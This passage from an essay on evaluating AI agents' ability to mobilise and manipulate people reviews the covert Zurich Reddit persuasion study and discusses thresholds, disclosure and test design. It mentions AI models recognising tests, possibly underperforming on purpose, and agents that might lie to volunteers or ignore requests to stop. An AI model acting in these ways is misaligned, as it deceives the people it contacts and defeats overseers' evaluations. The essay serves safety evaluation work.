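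The researchers argued that telling people about the AI would have made the study impossible. This has some merit, since people do react differently when they know they are talking to a machine. The researchers also argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. They said they had reviewed every comment to make sure it wasn't harmful, but they checked only for harm in individual comments. Sarah Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell, argued that the experiment had harmed the forum itself, because its members could no longer trust that they were talking to people.

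Ethical review didn't prevent any of this. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the faculty's ethics committee had advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but the advice wasn't binding. The university later formally warned the lead researcher, and the committee said it would become stricter and coordinate with online communities before such experiments.

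One of the moderators told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who approached them first. The moderators contrasted the Zurich study with work by OpenAI, which had used a downloaded copy of the forum to test how persuasive its models were, without experimenting on people who hadn't consented. That method is much safer, but it can't show how the people who wrote the original posts would have responded.

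Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, also call the Zurich experiment unethical while defending open experiments. The forum's users had at least invited strangers to argue with them. An evaluator who staged confrontations would have even less excuse for secrecy, because nobody has invited a stranger to lead them into a fight.

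### Models that notice the test

Hiding the test from the model may be justified, because a model that recognises a test may not behave as it would in real use. Claude has often shown signs of this in Anthropic's audits. The problem is probably worst in simulations, where every account and reply is artificial. A test with volunteers gives the model fewer clues, because they write real replies about a real meeting. A forecasting test is hard to disguise, and a model could do badly at it on purpose.

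An evaluator could measure how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its score by running the same task with more and fewer signs that it is a test. If the scores differed clearly, neither would be reliable on its own. If they were similar, the model might still have recognised both versions as tests.

Mistaking people for simulations would also be dangerous. An agent that believed the volunteers weren't real might lie to them or ignore their requests to stop. The evaluator therefore needs to be able to halt the agent immediately, however capable it seems.

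### What to publish

Disclosure in the Zurich case was nearly the reverse of what it should have been. The researchers decided not to publish their results, though Retraction Watch kept a copy of the preliminary findings. Reddit allowed the moderators to release an archive of the AI's comments, and the instructions for profiling users also became public. Those instructions included a false statement to the model that the users had given informed consent.

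The archive gave the public examples of covert persuasion but no reliable measurement of their effect. Jaidka and Ahmed could use it to study how the AI argued. But it doesn't show which model wrote each comment or whether the AI had adapted the comment to the reader, so nobody can use it to work out how much the profiling helped.

An evaluation of staged confrontations should report its sample sizes, attendance rates, costs and comparison with human organisers. These results would show governments and other developers how serious the risk is, while giving little help to someone planning an attack. The evaluator should keep the agent's instructions, its most successful messages and its method of choosing people private, because an attacker could find them directly useful.

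Withholding the test materials makes the result harder to check. Akbulut and colleagues published their testing protocols so that others could use them, which is reasonable for tests involving petitions and donations. For a more dangerous test, the evaluator could give the full materials to a few outside researchers and let them repeat the analysis. Readers would have to trust those researchers, but that is better than trusting only the company that made the model.

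### Thresholds for automation and thresholds for effect

A test needs a threshold at which the developer must add safeguards. Anthropic's tiers for harmful manipulation depend largely on how much of a campaign a model can automate. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much someone could change beliefs and behaviour by using the model. Effects also matter in European law. Akbulut and colleagues note that the AI Act bans manipulative techniques only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

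Automation is easier to measure before release, because evaluators can watch an agent run accounts on a simulated platform without involving anyone else. But an agent could automate every task without influencing anyone, much as the French advertising agency's fake news sites attracted little visible engagement.

A threshold based on effect is closer to the actual harm but much harder to apply, because ethical experiments can measure only harmless acts and the results depend on who takes part. Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons between participants in India and those in Britain or the United States. A model could therefore be below the threshold in one country and above it in another.

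Counting manipulative tactics in the model's messages isn't a good substitute for measuring how many people it sways. When Akbulut and colleagues told a model to use such tactics in conversations about public policy, the share of messages containing them rose from 8.8 to 30.3 percent, but the number of people it swayed didn't change significantly.

Automation and effect also multiply each other. If N is the number of people an operator can contact and d is the increase in each person's chance of turning up, then:

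extra people who turn up = N × d

Suppose one agent runs by itself and contacts a million people, but gets only one in 10,000 to turn out, or 100 people. Another needs constant human help and contacts only 1,000 people, but gets one in 100 to turn out, or 10 people. Under a threshold based only on the effect per person, the second agent would count as the greater risk, even though it brings out fewer people. A threshold based only on automation would fail if the first agent got just one person in a million to turn out, because it would still count as the greater risk despite bringing out one person to the second agent's 10.

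The number of extra people who turn up per hour of human work combines the agent's effect with its degree of automation. An evaluator could measure it with the dull meeting, where the illustrative figures were 2.3 for the agent and 0.12 for the human organisers. This measure has the weakness of every effect measured on volunteers, so a developer shouldn't wait for a high value before acting. A developer could reasonably use automation as the first threshold, because testing it takes few resources, and require an experiment with volunteers once a model crosses it.

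### Testing the links separately or together

Evaluators have strong reasons to test each link in the chain separately. This is safer because no single test has to contain everything needed for a confrontation, and it also shows where an agent fails. An attempt can't be more likely to succeed than its least likely link, so finding one link that the agent rarely completes is enough to show that a single attempt will rarely succeed.

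The objection to testing each link separately is that the links affect each other. Suppose that 1 percent of people have a 20 percent chance of responding to a provocation and the rest have none. In a test on randomly chosen volunteers, 0.2 percent would respond. But if the agent could choose its targets so that a quarter of them came from the responsive 1 percent, 5 percent would respond. An evaluator who tested targeting and persuasion separately, and then used the 0.2 percent figure to estimate the risk of the whole chain, would underestimate it by a factor of 25.

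Success at one link can also make success at another less likely. For example, the most responsive people on the two sides may live far apart, and a public call that attracts one side may also bring the police.

An evaluator could test some of the steps together using only harmless acts. Volunteers could let the agent read their public posts and choose which of them to invite to a dull meeting. Comparing their attendance with that of randomly chosen volunteers would show how much targeting helps. In another test, the agent could try to bring a choir and a walking club to the same park at the same time, with both groups having agreed to take part and having no quarrel with each other. This would be the first test of whether an agent can get two separate groups to the same place at once, although a choir is much more likely than an angry crowd to wait if the other group is late.
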